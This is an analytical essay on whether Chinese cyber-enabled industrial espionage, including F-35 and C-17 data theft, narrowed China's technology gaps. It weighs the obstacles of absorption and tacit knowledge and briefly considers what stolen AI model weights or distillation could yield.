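# Did cyber-enabled industrial espionage let China close technology gaps, and what does that imply for stolen AI?

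## What would it mean for espionage to close a technology gap?

Cyber-enabled industrial espionage means breaking into computers to copy a firm's technical or commercial secrets for the benefit of a foreign state or its companies. Since the mid-2000s, Western security experts have reported a steep rise in intrusions that appear to come from China, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Cyber Espionage and China's Dream of National "Return"*. Over the same two decades, Chinese companies and armed forces have moved closer to the world's best in many fields. American officials and academic specialists disagree about how much of this progress the intrusions explain.

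In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, then director of the US National Security Agency, called illicit activity in cyberspace in general the greatest transfer of wealth in history, International Business Times reported. In a later television interview, covered by IndustryWeek, he spoke of theft "by China and others". After leaving office he applied the phrase to Chinese theft alone, in Fox Business' *Chinese theft of US intellectual property 'greatest transfer of wealth' in history*. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, used the phrase "one of the largest transfers of wealth in human history" in Mead and Wray (2020), *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party*, the transcript of an event at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

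The sceptics accept that the intrusions happened. In *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (Belfer Center, 2015), Jon Lindsay saw "strong evidence" of aggressive Chinese campaigns but argued that China struggled to turn even lawfully obtained foreign data into a competitive advantage. Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, doubted that the campaign gave China a meaningful strategic advantage. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that the growing complexity of weapons has made the best systems harder to imitate, even for a country with good spies.

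All of them put the difficulty in absorption, the work of turning acquired information into knowledge that an organisation can use. This depends on the organisation's absorptive capacity, meaning its skills, suppliers, equipment and experience. The organisation also needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and organisations hold through practice, which an intruder can't get by copying files because no document fully records it.

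### Three claims under one slogan

A technology gap is the distance in performance, productivity or time between a country's products and the best in the world. Describing Chinese espionage as a great transfer of wealth conflates three claims: that intruders took a great deal, that the victims suffered for it, and that China's technology gaps narrowed as a result. Officials mostly offer evidence for the first two claims, while scholars mostly dispute the third, so both could be right.

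The easiest of these claims to support is that intruders took a lot of data. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think the danger is overstated, but their Washington Post article *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) cites reports of more than 50 terabytes of stolen data on US stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines. That volume doesn't show whether anyone in China read the files, or whether they included the useful pages.

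Harm is harder to establish, because copying leaves the owner with the original. The owner suffers when somebody uses the copy to win a sale, undercut a price or prepare for a negotiation. Officials usually support the claim of harm with loss estimates, such as the $250 billion a year in an estimate Alexander cited from the security firm Symantec. Harm also need not involve technology. The intruders in Night Dragon, a campaign against US oil companies, wanted bid information and potential sites for future operations, according to *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. A company that loses an auction because a rival has seen its bid is worse off, even though the rival's drilling technology has not improved.

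Espionage may also narrow a military gap without displacing any American sales in China. US contractors cannot legally sell fighters to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so a Chinese fighter built with stolen American data does not replace one they could have sold there.

The criminal case of Xiaorong You shows how a single dollar figure can blur these distinctions. You, an engineer at Coca-Cola and later at Eastman Chemical, committed insider theft, in which an employee or contractor with legitimate access takes secrets, rather than an outsider breaking in. She took trade secrets about food-packaging coatings free of bisphenol-A, a chemical with possible health risks, and planned with a Chinese company to compete against the owners. According to ITIF, companies had spent about $120 million developing such coatings. That figure measures development spending, not the owners' loss or the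 Chinese company's gain. The owners still had their secrets, and US authorities disrupted the scheme. A jury convicted her in 2021.

### The counterfactual

Theft narrowed a gap only if Chinese engineers built something better, or built it sooner, than they would have without it. Every claim about whether theft closed a gap therefore depends on what would have happened without the theft, which nobody can observe.

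Take some invented numbers. A Chinese industry trails the world's best by fifteen years in 2005 and by five years in 2020, so the gap has narrowed by ten years. The contribution of theft is a different quantity:

contribution of theft = (gap in 2020 without theft) − (gap in 2020 with theft)

If the industry would have trailed by seven years without theft, then theft accounts for two of the ten years. If it would have trailed by five years anyway, theft accounts for none of them, however many files the intruders copied. Theft's contribution could even be negative if firms copied when they should have been learning to design. Lindsay and Cheung warn that overreliance on economic espionage may impede China's industrial rise. Theft can also narrow the gap by slowing the leader, if victims lose revenue and cut their research.

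A narrowed gap does not by itself show that espionage narrowed it. Much of international relations theory assumes an "advantage of backwardness", in which a rising country catches up by free-riding on research that the leaders have already paid for. Gilli and Gilli reject this assumption for modern weapons, but in any industry where it holds, the gap should shrink even without espionage.

China also had many other ways to get technology. *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, surveyed both legal and illegal channels. *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research, Development* (Cheung, 2014) did the same for the defence industry, and *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Matt Brazil, 2025) added smuggling and falsified end-users. The table combines their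 lists with cases from ITIF.

| Channel | Legal status | Example or scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports and licences | Legal within export controls | Western firms supply engines and avionics for the C919 airliner | Cheung |
| Investment and acquisition | Legal, with government review of some deals | Chinese investors joined 10–16% of US venture deals in 2015–2017 | Brown and Singh |
| Joint ventures and co-production | Legal, sometimes a condition of doing business | McDonnell let Chinese factories make parts of the airliners that China bought | ITIF |
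| Study abroad | Legal | 328,000 Chinese students at US colleges in 2016 | Brown and Singh |
| Research centres abroad | Legal | Baidu's deep-learning institute in Silicon Valley, from 2013 | Brown and Singh |
| Recruitment of experts | Legal in itself, though some recruits stole secrets | Thousand Talents Program, from 2008 | ITIF |
| Open sources | Legal | A public service with 26 million foreign journals, patents and reports | Brown and Singh |
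| Smuggling and false end-users | Illegal | A revival of smuggling after new US technology controls | Brazil |
| Insider theft | Illegal | Xiaorong You's coatings secrets | ITIF |
| Computer intrusion | Illegal | Theft of Google source code, disclosed in 2010 | ITIF |

China's own research should be counted alongside these channels. Brown and Singh, whose figures mostly date from 2017 or earlier, report that China planned to raise research spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2020, from 2.1% in the previous plan period. They also report that China awarded nearly 1.3 million degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2014, compared with about 525,000 in the United States. They cite the Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016, which ran on Chinese-designed processors, whereas its predecessor had used Intel's.

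Legal transfers can produce the same visible gains as spying. The journalist John Fialka, whom ITIF cites, reports that as Chinese factories learned to make nose cones and fuselages for McDonnell's airliners, new Chinese fighters began to appear with better-made fuselages and aluminium skins. Cheung traces the largest defence gains of the 1990s and early 2000s to former Soviet technology, which China obtained with and without permission after the Soviet collapse. He thinks this access may have advanced parts of the industry by a generation or more. He writes that espionage played an important and growing role, but that its value was hard to gauge.

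Chinese policy also deliberately mixes the channels, so a stolen drawing enters the same process as a licensed one. Official plans call for industry to "introduce, digest, absorb, and re-innovate" foreign technology, and Cheung describes a network of laboratories and engineering centres that combine foreign and domestic knowledge.

The usual question, what percentage of China's progress came from theft, is partly ill-posed because stolen technology can depend on other inputs to be useful. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014), attributed better Chinese weapons to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology acquired both commercially and through espionage. If a product needs both a modern factory and a stolen design, removing either one loses the whole product, so each looks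 responsible for 100% of the gain and the shares add up to 200%. It makes more sense to ask how much later or worse the product would have been without the stolen design.

The Washington Post article argues that foreign data helps most when a country is "almost there", with one or a few problems left to solve. Such a country might soon have solved them by itself, in which case the theft saved little time. But it might also have needed much longer. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost.

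The best evidence that espionage closed a gap would be a record of failure before the theft and success soon after. Mead and Wray offers some evidence of earlier failure. Shan Shi, a scientist in Texas, stole secrets about syntactic foam, a material for submarines, and Wray said that China paid for the theft because it had been unable to replicate the technology. But Wray was speaking as head of the FBI, which investigates such crimes, and even if he was right, we don't know how much longer China would have kept failing without the theft.

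### Three kinds of payoff

Stolen data can also be valuable without closing a gap in industry, and each kind of value needs its own yardstick.

If espionage helps an industry, the benefit should appear in its market share, prices, product quality or productivity. Economists often use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, as a measure of technology and efficiency. If a stolen process lets a factory make more with the same workers and machines, its TFP rises. TFP also rises when a factory gets a better manager, so to link a rise to espionage, researchers need to compare it with TFP changes in similar firms or industries that received no stolen data.

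Because no market prices the military benefits of espionage, the relevant measures are how well a weapon performs and how many years its designers saved. A state may spend enormous sums for either, so data on the F-35 fighter could be worth having even if no Chinese company ever sold a comparable aircraft at a profit.

Espionage for intelligence yields knowledge about people and plans. The intruders who took more than 21 million records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, could use them to find officials to recruit or watch, but gained no technical designs. US authorities say the Salt Typhoon campaign compromised telecommunications networks, where call records can show who talks to whom. These thefts may be among China's most valuable, but they do not directly narrow a technology gap.

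### The campaigns, from the mid-2000s to 2026

Dates and descriptions up to 2018 come from ITIF unless the entry names another source. The periods listed are when the activity took place, often years before it became public.

- 2006–2018: two hackers with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, target companies in many industries, US prosecutors allege.
- From 2008: Night Dragon collects business data from US oil companies, with the Chinese state's exact role unknown.
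- 2009–2010: Operation Aurora takes Google source code and targets several dozen other corporations.
- 2011: intruders breach the security company RSA, an attack that Alexander later blamed on China, Dark Reading reported.
- 2011–2018: hackers working with the ministry's Hainan branch target defence contractors, an airline and aircraft companies, by the account of US prosecutors.
- 2014: the United States charges five officers of PLA Unit 61398, the group that security researchers call APT1.
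- 2014–2015: intruders take the OPM records and the data of 80 million customers of the health insurer Anthem, as Wray recounts in Mead and Wray.
- 2015: presidents Obama and Xi agree that neither government will support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage.
- 2016–2023: the Chinese company i-Soon works with state security agencies to break into email accounts, phones and servers, according to an indictment that The Hans India's *China's cyber espionage becomes harder to contain due to AI-enabled scale, speed* describes.
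- 2017: the Chinese military takes personal data on 150 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, again by Wray's account.
- June 2026: iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports activity by a group with the label UNC6508.
- September 2026: a China-linked intruder has stolen thousands of documents over several months, reports Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign*.

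Trends are hard to infer from such a list. The security firm FireEye counted 60 compromises by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. The drop suggests that the Obama–Xi agreement worked, but Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom ITIF quotes, cautioned that the intruders might simply have become stealthier. Similarly, the security firm Trellix found a 41.4% fall in Chinese state activity for April to September 2026, but its researchers said that the fall might reflect changes in targets, infrastructure or visibility, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026). One Chinese-linked group stayed inside an Asian telecommunications provider for more than four years before anyone noticed.

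### What a thief can take from an AI developer

The newest accusations concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A trained model consists of its architecture and its model weights, which are the numbers set by training. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. AI research secrets are a developer's unpublished training methods, data recipes, code and experimental results. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another.

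Distillation needs no break-in, since anyone with an account can collect outputs. CoinGeek's *Chinese hackers top threat to AI, IP tech firms* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House science office accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington denied allegations of state-led corporate espionage. The recipient of stolen research secrets still has to build something with them, as with the blueprints in older cases. Stolen weights are much closer to a finished product, and a thief with suitable computers could run the model without learning how to train it.

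## Why is stolen technical data hard to turn into products and weapons?

Stolen technical data is worth little until somebody builds something from it. Lindsay and Cheung divide the route from theft to product into three stages: acquisition, absorption and application. In the application stage, a company or an army uses what it has learned to outperform a competitor. Data can lose value at every stage, so a very successful intrusion may still lead to a mediocre product or none.

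### Acquisition

Engineers trying to solve a technical problem know best what data to steal, but they usually don't carry out the intrusions. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, suggest that requests from Chinese defence researchers went up through their own organisation before reaching the military department in charge of computer intrusions. This is partly guesswork, since outsiders know little about the process. If it is right, a question about a turbine coating would pass through several offices where nobody works on turbines, and the intruder who finally receives it may not know which of two similar folders contains the answer.

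The files may also be incomplete. Mauro Gilli told the magazine The Diplomat that stolen designs may lack technical details, predate later changes or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. They may leave out how to produce a material or how to make the parts work together. He still thought having the designs was much better than not having them.

The volume of stolen data is another obstacle. Lindsay's brief for the Belfer Center lists information overload among the underappreciated problems of Chinese cyber operators, who have to make sense of petabytes of stolen data (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Suppose a thief has 50 terabytes of documents and each page takes up one megabyte. An analyst who read 500 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 400 years to read all 50 million pages. Search software greatly shortens this, but someone still has to know what to search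 for.

### Absorption

Somebody then has to translate the useful files and pass them to people who can use them. China has a large system for this. According to a 2006 assessment that Cheung and colleagues cite, about 400 centres with some 50,000 staff analysed and circulated foreign technical information. Nearly all of their material came from open sources, however, and intelligence from the military's spies probably reached only the military part of the system. The need for secrecy therefore makes stolen files harder to use. Circulating a file widely risks revealing what the agency took and how, but restricting it may keep it from engineers who could use it.

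Even if the right engineer gets the file, whether it helps depends on the absorptive capacity of the engineer's organisation. Cheung and colleagues, borrowing from two management scholars, divide this into potential capacity (the ability to obtain and understand outside knowledge) and realised capacity (the ability to combine that knowledge with existing skills and produce something). They think China had plenty of potential capacity between the 1950s and the 1990s but did too little to develop realised capacity.

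Their main example is a jet engine that China acquired legally. In 1975 the Xian Aero-Engine Company agreed to build the Spey Mk 202, a British engine from the 1960s, under licence. It received lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. But it planned to assemble only ten engines, six of them from Rolls-Royce kits, because the Chinese side believed it could copy the engine by taking a few apart. It kept the visiting Rolls-Royce experts out of the factory and questioned them at their hotels. The baffled experts pointed out that Xian would learn to make the engine only by producing it in series. China certified its own version, the Qinling, in about 2003, nearly three decades after the deal, and serial production began later that decade.

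A thief would have had less help than Xian did, with no training courses and no experts to question. Still, the Spey case does not show that learning to make a foreign jet engine must take thirty years. Chinese leaders gave priority to missiles and nuclear weapons, the Cultural Revolution disrupted the industry, and engine research got very little money. China spent 150 million yuan over twenty years on an earlier engine, about 5% of the cost of a comparable Western programme. A richer and better-run programme would presumably have finished sooner. But the experts' point about production also applies to stolen data, because taking an engine apart reveals its shape without teaching anyone how to make it reliably.

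Much of what Xian missed was tacit knowledge. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's article in *International Security*, gives several reasons why this knowledge isn't written down. Designers use judgement to choose materials, parts and manufacturing methods, and someone with thirty years in manufacturing may see that one design will be easier to make without being able to explain why. Teams also learn from failed prototypes, but they rarely write down everything they learned. Someone who sees only the final drawing can't tell which odd features are essential and which exist only because of an old budget or supplier.

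Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. In the 1980s, the United States made a material codenamed Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more, it failed repeatedly because few records of the process existed and almost all the experts had retired or left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. Gilli and Gilli treat this as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, but the Americans lacked documents as well as people, so the case can't show how far a full set of documents would have taken them.

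### Application

An organisation that understands a design may still be unable to make it. Soviet spies in the John Walker ring obtained information on how the US Navy manufactured its quiet submarine propellers. The work required computer-controlled milling machines more precise than Soviet ones, so Soviet industry could not use the information with the equipment it had. Missing equipment is easier to fix than missing experience, because a country can buy a machine if someone will sell it. Gilli and Gilli note that Chinese companies bought foreign machinery for making sophisticated weapons.

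If the original maker's supplier won't sell to the imitator, the imitator has to substitute a local part, which may not work with the parts around it. Mauro Gilli told Gady that even a perfect component may corrode too quickly because of an electrochemical reaction with the part next to it. To find such faults, an aircraft maker needs supersonic wind tunnels, radars that operate at different frequencies, experienced test pilots and people who can interpret the results. Stolen test reports won't help much if nobody can judge whether they apply to a modified aircraft.

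Finally, the product has to compete with what rivals have by the time it is ready, a stage Lindsay and Cheung call competitive application. The Spey was a generation ahead of Chinese engines when Xian bought it, but its design was about forty years old by the time the Qinling, which was based on it, entered serial production. The same kind of delay can ruin a commercial product if customers have moved on to something better or cheaper.

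### The argument from complexity

Gilli and Gilli think these obstacles have grown so much since the late nineteenth century that they outweigh all the help that globalisation and computer intrusion provide.

Weapons have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Problems can multiply faster than parts because parts interfere with each other. A machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 500 parts make about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, so the formula exaggerates the work, but it shows why a machine with 600 times as many parts could be far more than 600 times as hard to get right.

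In a complex machine, small errors can disable the whole system. A variation of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a jet engine. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft more visible to radar. An imitator who gets nearly every detail right may therefore still build an aircraft that crashes or shows up on radar.

An imitator therefore needs an industrial base close to the original maker's. This was easier to achieve when industries shared tools and skills. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a carmaker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to produce them. Making modern weapons requires skills that civilian factories don't have and that take years to build. Workers in naval shipbuilding, for example, need six to eight years to reach 90% of their best productivity.

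The knowledge is also now spread across organisations rather than held by individuals. About fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruits one of them gets a fraction of what the team knows. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

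According to the journal's summary of Gilli and Gilli's article, imitation "no longer saves time or money". In the article itself, they make a weaker claim: they expect rising powers to catch up only through long and expensive trial and error, and they deny that China is destined to fail. The weaker claim is easier to defend because it allows for theft saving some, but not most, of the time needed to catch up.

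The F-22 fighter may be the case that supports them best, although it involved no theft. The United States stopped making the aircraft in 2011. In 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what it had paid for the whole fleet, even though the Americans owned the designs and had recent experience building the aircraft. A foreign government with only copied files would also have to build a production line, and it would have to learn what the Americans already knew.

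### The Dreadnought comparison

Gilli and Gilli test their theory by comparing two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with turbines, heavy long-range guns and the firepower of two or three of its predecessors. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and Germany wanted to match it.

Germany was badly placed to do so. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience building modern ones. It had limited access to British technology and made poor use of what it had. The German navy had known of the all-big-gun concept since 1903, but its yards kept producing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who led the navy, feared that costlier ships would break up the political coalition behind his budget, and he obstructed research on turbines.

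Yet Germany caught up in three to five years. By 1910–11 even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of Krupp armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of a British rival's armour. According to the figures Gilli and Gilli use, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. They infer that the two fleets were roughly equal in technology, though hit rates also depend on crews and tactics.

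They argue that China had foreign investment, purchased components, Russian advisers and stolen American designs, all of which Germany lacked. Yet by their account, China's J-20 stealth fighter was still inferior to the F-22 after some twenty years. If theft and globalisation made imitation easy, China should have caught up faster than Germany.

One weakness of the comparison is that Germany started closer to the leader than China did. Germany was inexperienced in building battleships, but it was among the world's leading industrial countries. Their own account of its success notes that Krupp already knew how to make excellent steel and that the German chemical industry could make better propellant. China in the 1990s was far behind in almost everything an aircraft needs. Germany's starting position may explain why it caught up better than the simplicity of battleships does.

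Japan helps to separate these explanations because the article uses it as an example of both successful and failed imitation. In 1905 its navy mostly sailed British-made warships. By 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s, however, Japan developed the F-2 fighter, which was no better than the F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much. Backwardness can't explain that failure, because Japan was then a world leader in high technology and had worked with American weapons makers for decades. One fighter is weak evidence, but it supports the theory better than the contrast between Germany and China does.

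### What the critics said

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology who wrote about the article in The Diplomat, accepted its argument for stealth aircraft but questioned the comparison with Dreadnought. He described the battleship as an "architectural" innovation, meaning a new arrangement of existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had the idea of an all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel, and China seemed to have mastered those better than stealth.

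Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that several of Dreadnought's technologies were new or still emerging. For example, the Royal Navy did not choose its fire-control system until 1913. They also argued that the F-22 would count as an architectural innovation by Farley's standard, since it combined improved versions of earlier stealth, engines and sensors. The F-117 had looked as large as a golf ball on radar, and the F-22 looked as large as a marble. This fairly answers the charge that they compared two different kinds of innovation. It doesn't answer Farley's point about precision-guided weapons, which suggests that the theory covers only part of what a modern army buys.

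Farley's broader objection was that many useful weapons are simpler than a stealth fighter. Many industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, and whether they do depends more on political choices and international norms than on technical difficulty. Simple weapons can also threaten complicated ones. Gady told Mauro Gilli that a long-range anti-ship missile costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to a little over a million, while the newest US aircraft carrier cost more than $13 billion. Gilli called the objection valid but answered that China was also building aircraft carriers, fighters and submarines, so either its leaders doubted that missiles were enough or they were wasting their money.

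That answer shows that China wants complex weapons, but stolen data may still be useful for simpler ones, where an imitator can tolerate more errors. In the same interview, Gilli dismissed earlier forecasts of cheap and widespread drone warfare, but both sides in the war in Ukraine have since used cheap drones in enormous numbers.

An imperfect copy may also be good enough for its purpose. Farley noted that China trails the United States in stealth but leads every other country, a point Gilli and Gilli discussed in The Diplomat. Whether the gap matters therefore depends on the opponent, since a fighter that would lose to an F-22 might still beat the aircraft that most of China's neighbours can fly.

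Farley also thought the article left out important causes. Export controls, intellectual property law and anti-proliferation treaties keep countries like China from getting technology, so legal barriers may partly explain why imitation is slow. He also suspected that the legitimate arms trade, in which the seller helps the buyer set up production, spreads technology better than hacking does. Gilli and Gilli could agree with this second point, since such deals put experienced people in the same factory as learners.

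In work that Gilli and Gilli quote, Michael Horowitz warned that closer links with the commercial sector could make military technology increasingly "lootable", so that armed forces could quickly reverse-engineer each other's systems. Gilli and Gilli argue that these links have weakened where they matter most, because technologies such as stealth and data fusion often have no commercial use. How well Horowitz's warning applies depends on how much of a given weapon comes from commercial technology. It fits a weapon built largely from commercial electronics better than it fits a stealth fighter's engine. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate over imitation and rising powers in the same journal, *International Security*.

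Lindsay also set out his doubts about absorption in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity*, an article in International Security. In Brenner and Lindsay (2015), *Correspondence*, Joel Brenner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that Lindsay drew broad conclusions that Brenner doubted applied short of all-out war with China, and that he had not discussed the lesser conflicts that mark the relationship. Lindsay argued in his Belfer Center brief that the costs of espionage are far smaller than the gains from an interdependent economy, and that both countries have strong incentives for restraint.

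Brenner's objection is compatible with the argument about absorption, since China could be bad at copying jet engines and still gain from cyber operations in peacetime. But it limits what we can conclude from that argument, because a military that can't copy a radar may still learn from the stolen files how to jam it. Jamming a radar probably takes a smaller industrial base than building one.

### China got better at absorbing technology

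A country's ability to absorb foreign technology also changes over time, and most of the arguments above rely on evidence from before 2019. Cheung and colleagues date China's first serious efforts at absorption to the end of the 1990s. Spending on foreign technology, and on assimilating it within Chinese organisations, rose gradually from the 1990s and faster from the early to mid-2000s. Cheung and colleagues conclude that foreign technology, and the defence industry's growing ability to absorb it, contributed most to the industry's turnaround over the two decades before 2019, ahead of higher investment, reform and a better scientific workforce.

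China changed how it acquired engines after the Spey. It bought large numbers of finished Russian engines for immediate use while negotiating for licences and joint development. Russia also agreed to build a plant where Chinese technicians could repair the engines. This gave them long experience with working engines, which Xian's ten samples had not provided.

China also hired people who had the tacit knowledge it lacked, including hundreds of Russian defence scientists and engineers after the Soviet collapse. Gilli and Gilli report that Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter and make some of its key materials, and they stress that people pass on tacit knowledge best face to face. A country that steals the documents and hires some of the people has a better chance of reproducing the technology than one that does either alone, although no group of recruits knows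 everything their old organisation knew.

None of this evidence shows how much computer intrusion contributed. Cheung and colleagues mostly describe policies, organisations and new weapons on parade. If they are right about the trend, a file stolen in 2015 was more useful to China than the same file would have been in 1995. Technology may also have made stolen files more useful. Gilli and Gilli thought in 2018 that artificial intelligence could complement human intuition but not replace it, though AI systems were much weaker then. Language models now make it easier to translate and sort stolen files, which helps in the early stages, but they can't supply missing equipment such as a wind tunnel.

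### How many years could theft save?

Even a very valuable theft may save only a modest part of a programme's development time. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon takes 15 years to develop, with 5 years of design, 4 years of prototyping and 6 years of testing and production. If stolen drawings halve the design phase and change nothing else, the thief saves 2.5 years, or 17% of the total.

The years saved equal the length of each phase times the fraction of it that theft removes, summed over all phases, minus any time the stolen data adds. The table applies this rule under different assumptions.

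| Effect of the theft | Years saved | New length in years | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design takes half as long | 2.5 | 12.5 | 17% |
| Design takes half as long, but sorting and checking the files adds a year | 1.5 | 13.5 | 10% |
| Design takes no time at all | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Design takes half as long, and test data cuts the last phase by a third | 4.5 | 10.5 | 30% |
| Design and the last phase both take half as long | 5.5 | 9.5 | 37% |

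Even perfect stolen drawings can save at most a third of the time in this programme, because ten years of other work remain. Test data can save more time than better drawings can. A record of which materials cracked and which software failed helps the thief avoid the same failures, which can shorten the last phase, the longest in this example. But the thief gets the full benefit only if the copy closely resembles the original. If it has a different engine, many of the old tests no longer apply and the engineers have to run their own.

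In 1985, the CIA drew on classified Soviet documents to estimate how much time stolen Western technology could save Soviet weapons programmes, as Cheung and colleagues recount. It could shorten a weapon's research and development by up to two years if the project was already advanced, and by up to five years if it was at an early stage. Those savings would be at most 13% and 33% of a 15-year programme. These were upper limits from an intelligence agency in the middle of an arms race, and the Soviet campaign collected hardware as well as documents, by legal and illegal means.

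The CIA also thought that the campaign benefited nearly every Soviet military research project, more than 5,000 a year by the early 1980s. The Soviet defence industry still fell further behind in the last decades of the Cold War. Saving a few years on each project does not narrow a gap if the leader is moving faster, although the Soviet Union might have fallen behind even sooner without the theft.

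## What did China gain from stealing F-35 data?

The F-35 Lightning II, or Joint Strike Fighter, is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. It is probably the most cited example of a weapon whose secrets China stole. There is good evidence that intruders took a large amount of F-35 data, and two Chinese stealth fighters flew within a few years of the first thefts. But no public evidence links any part of either aircraft to a particular stolen file. The best available test is to compare what the intruders took, and when, with what Chinese engineers built.

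### What the intruders took

*Computer Spies Breach Fighter-Jet Project* (Gorman, Cole and Dreazen, The Wall Street Journal, April 2009) gave the first detailed account. Current and former officials told the newspaper that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics, starting in 2007 or earlier. The intruders got in through the networks of two or three contractors, and at least one breach apparently occurred in Turkey. Investigators traced the intrusions to known Chinese internet addresses with a "high level of certainty". They couldn't tell exactly what was taken, because the intruders had encrypted the data while stealing it.

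Lockheed Martin disputed the story. Its chief financial officer said that, to the company's knowledge, nobody had ever breached classified information, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program*. The article points out that the newspaper and the company could both be right, since a contractor can lose a lot of sensitive data without losing anything classified. Joel Brenner, then the US counterintelligence chief and later a critic of Lindsay's work on Chinese cyber operations, publicly warned that month that fighter programmes had been compromised.

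In January 2015, Der Spiegel published slides that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). An archive lists them as NSA's *Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Technology* (2015) and dates them to 2011. According to The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack* (2015), the slides describe "many terabytes" of stolen F-35 data, including the number and types of radar modules and detailed engine schematics. The schematics covered methods for cooling exhaust gases, treatments for leading and trailing edges, and maps of how the aft deck heats up.

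Some news reports overstated what the slides showed. The Hacker News (2015) wrote that spies took as much as 50 terabytes about the F-35, but that figure covers all the programmes on the slides, including the B-2 bomber, the F-22 fighter and space-based lasers. The Diplomat described the stolen F-35 data as top secret. The slides themselves were top secret, but the F-35 programme office said they showed only unclassified data about the jet, according to The Washington Times (2015). China denied any involvement. The slides and the 2009 article may describe the same intrusions, since both accounts go back to 2007, so adding their totals could count the same files twice.

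The evidence in the Su Bin case is much firmer but concerns much less data. Su, a Chinese citizen with an aviation business, worked with two Chinese military officers from 2008 to 2014. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted telling one of them which files to steal, translating some of the stolen material and hoping to sell it. The officer would break into a company's network and email Su a list of its files, then go back for the ones Su marked as useful. In January 2010, Su went through a 1,467-page list of files on the C-17, Boeing's military transport aircraft, and highlighted 146 files and folders. He could tell his partners which files mattered, which the intruders described in earlier sections didn't know.

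The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) identifies two of the fighter documents. One was the F-35 Flight Test Plan, which set out how many test aircraft Lockheed Martin would build, how many hours they would fly, and how engineers would test each component. John Korstian, who was responsible for the plan, said it had taken 59,959 hours of work. His version dated from August 2001. Su emailed a copy in May 2012 with Chinese text between the English passages. That copy contained photographs of a test aircraft that did not exist in 2001, so the group had also obtained some later material.

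The other document was a training presentation of more than 140 pages on the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the F-22. Carrying missiles internally helps hide an aircraft from radar. The hacker photographed the presentation on a computer screen, and the FBI found five of the images. Nicolas DeSimini, who had led the technical work on the launcher, said someone could use the illustrations and descriptions to reverse-engineer much of the launcher. He was describing the whole presentation, so five images might have been less useful.

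The group took far more data on the C-17, though the amount seems uncertain. The Register's *We found US MILITARY AIRCRAFT INTEL during raid on alleged Chinese hacker* (2014) reports the hackers' claim of 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes, while the prosecutors' sentencing response cites a claim of 85,000 files. The hackers also wrote that their work would let China "rapidly catch up with US levels". They were trying to impress their superiors and Su was trying to find buyers, so both had reasons to exaggerate. A US court sentenced Su to 46 months in prison in 2016.

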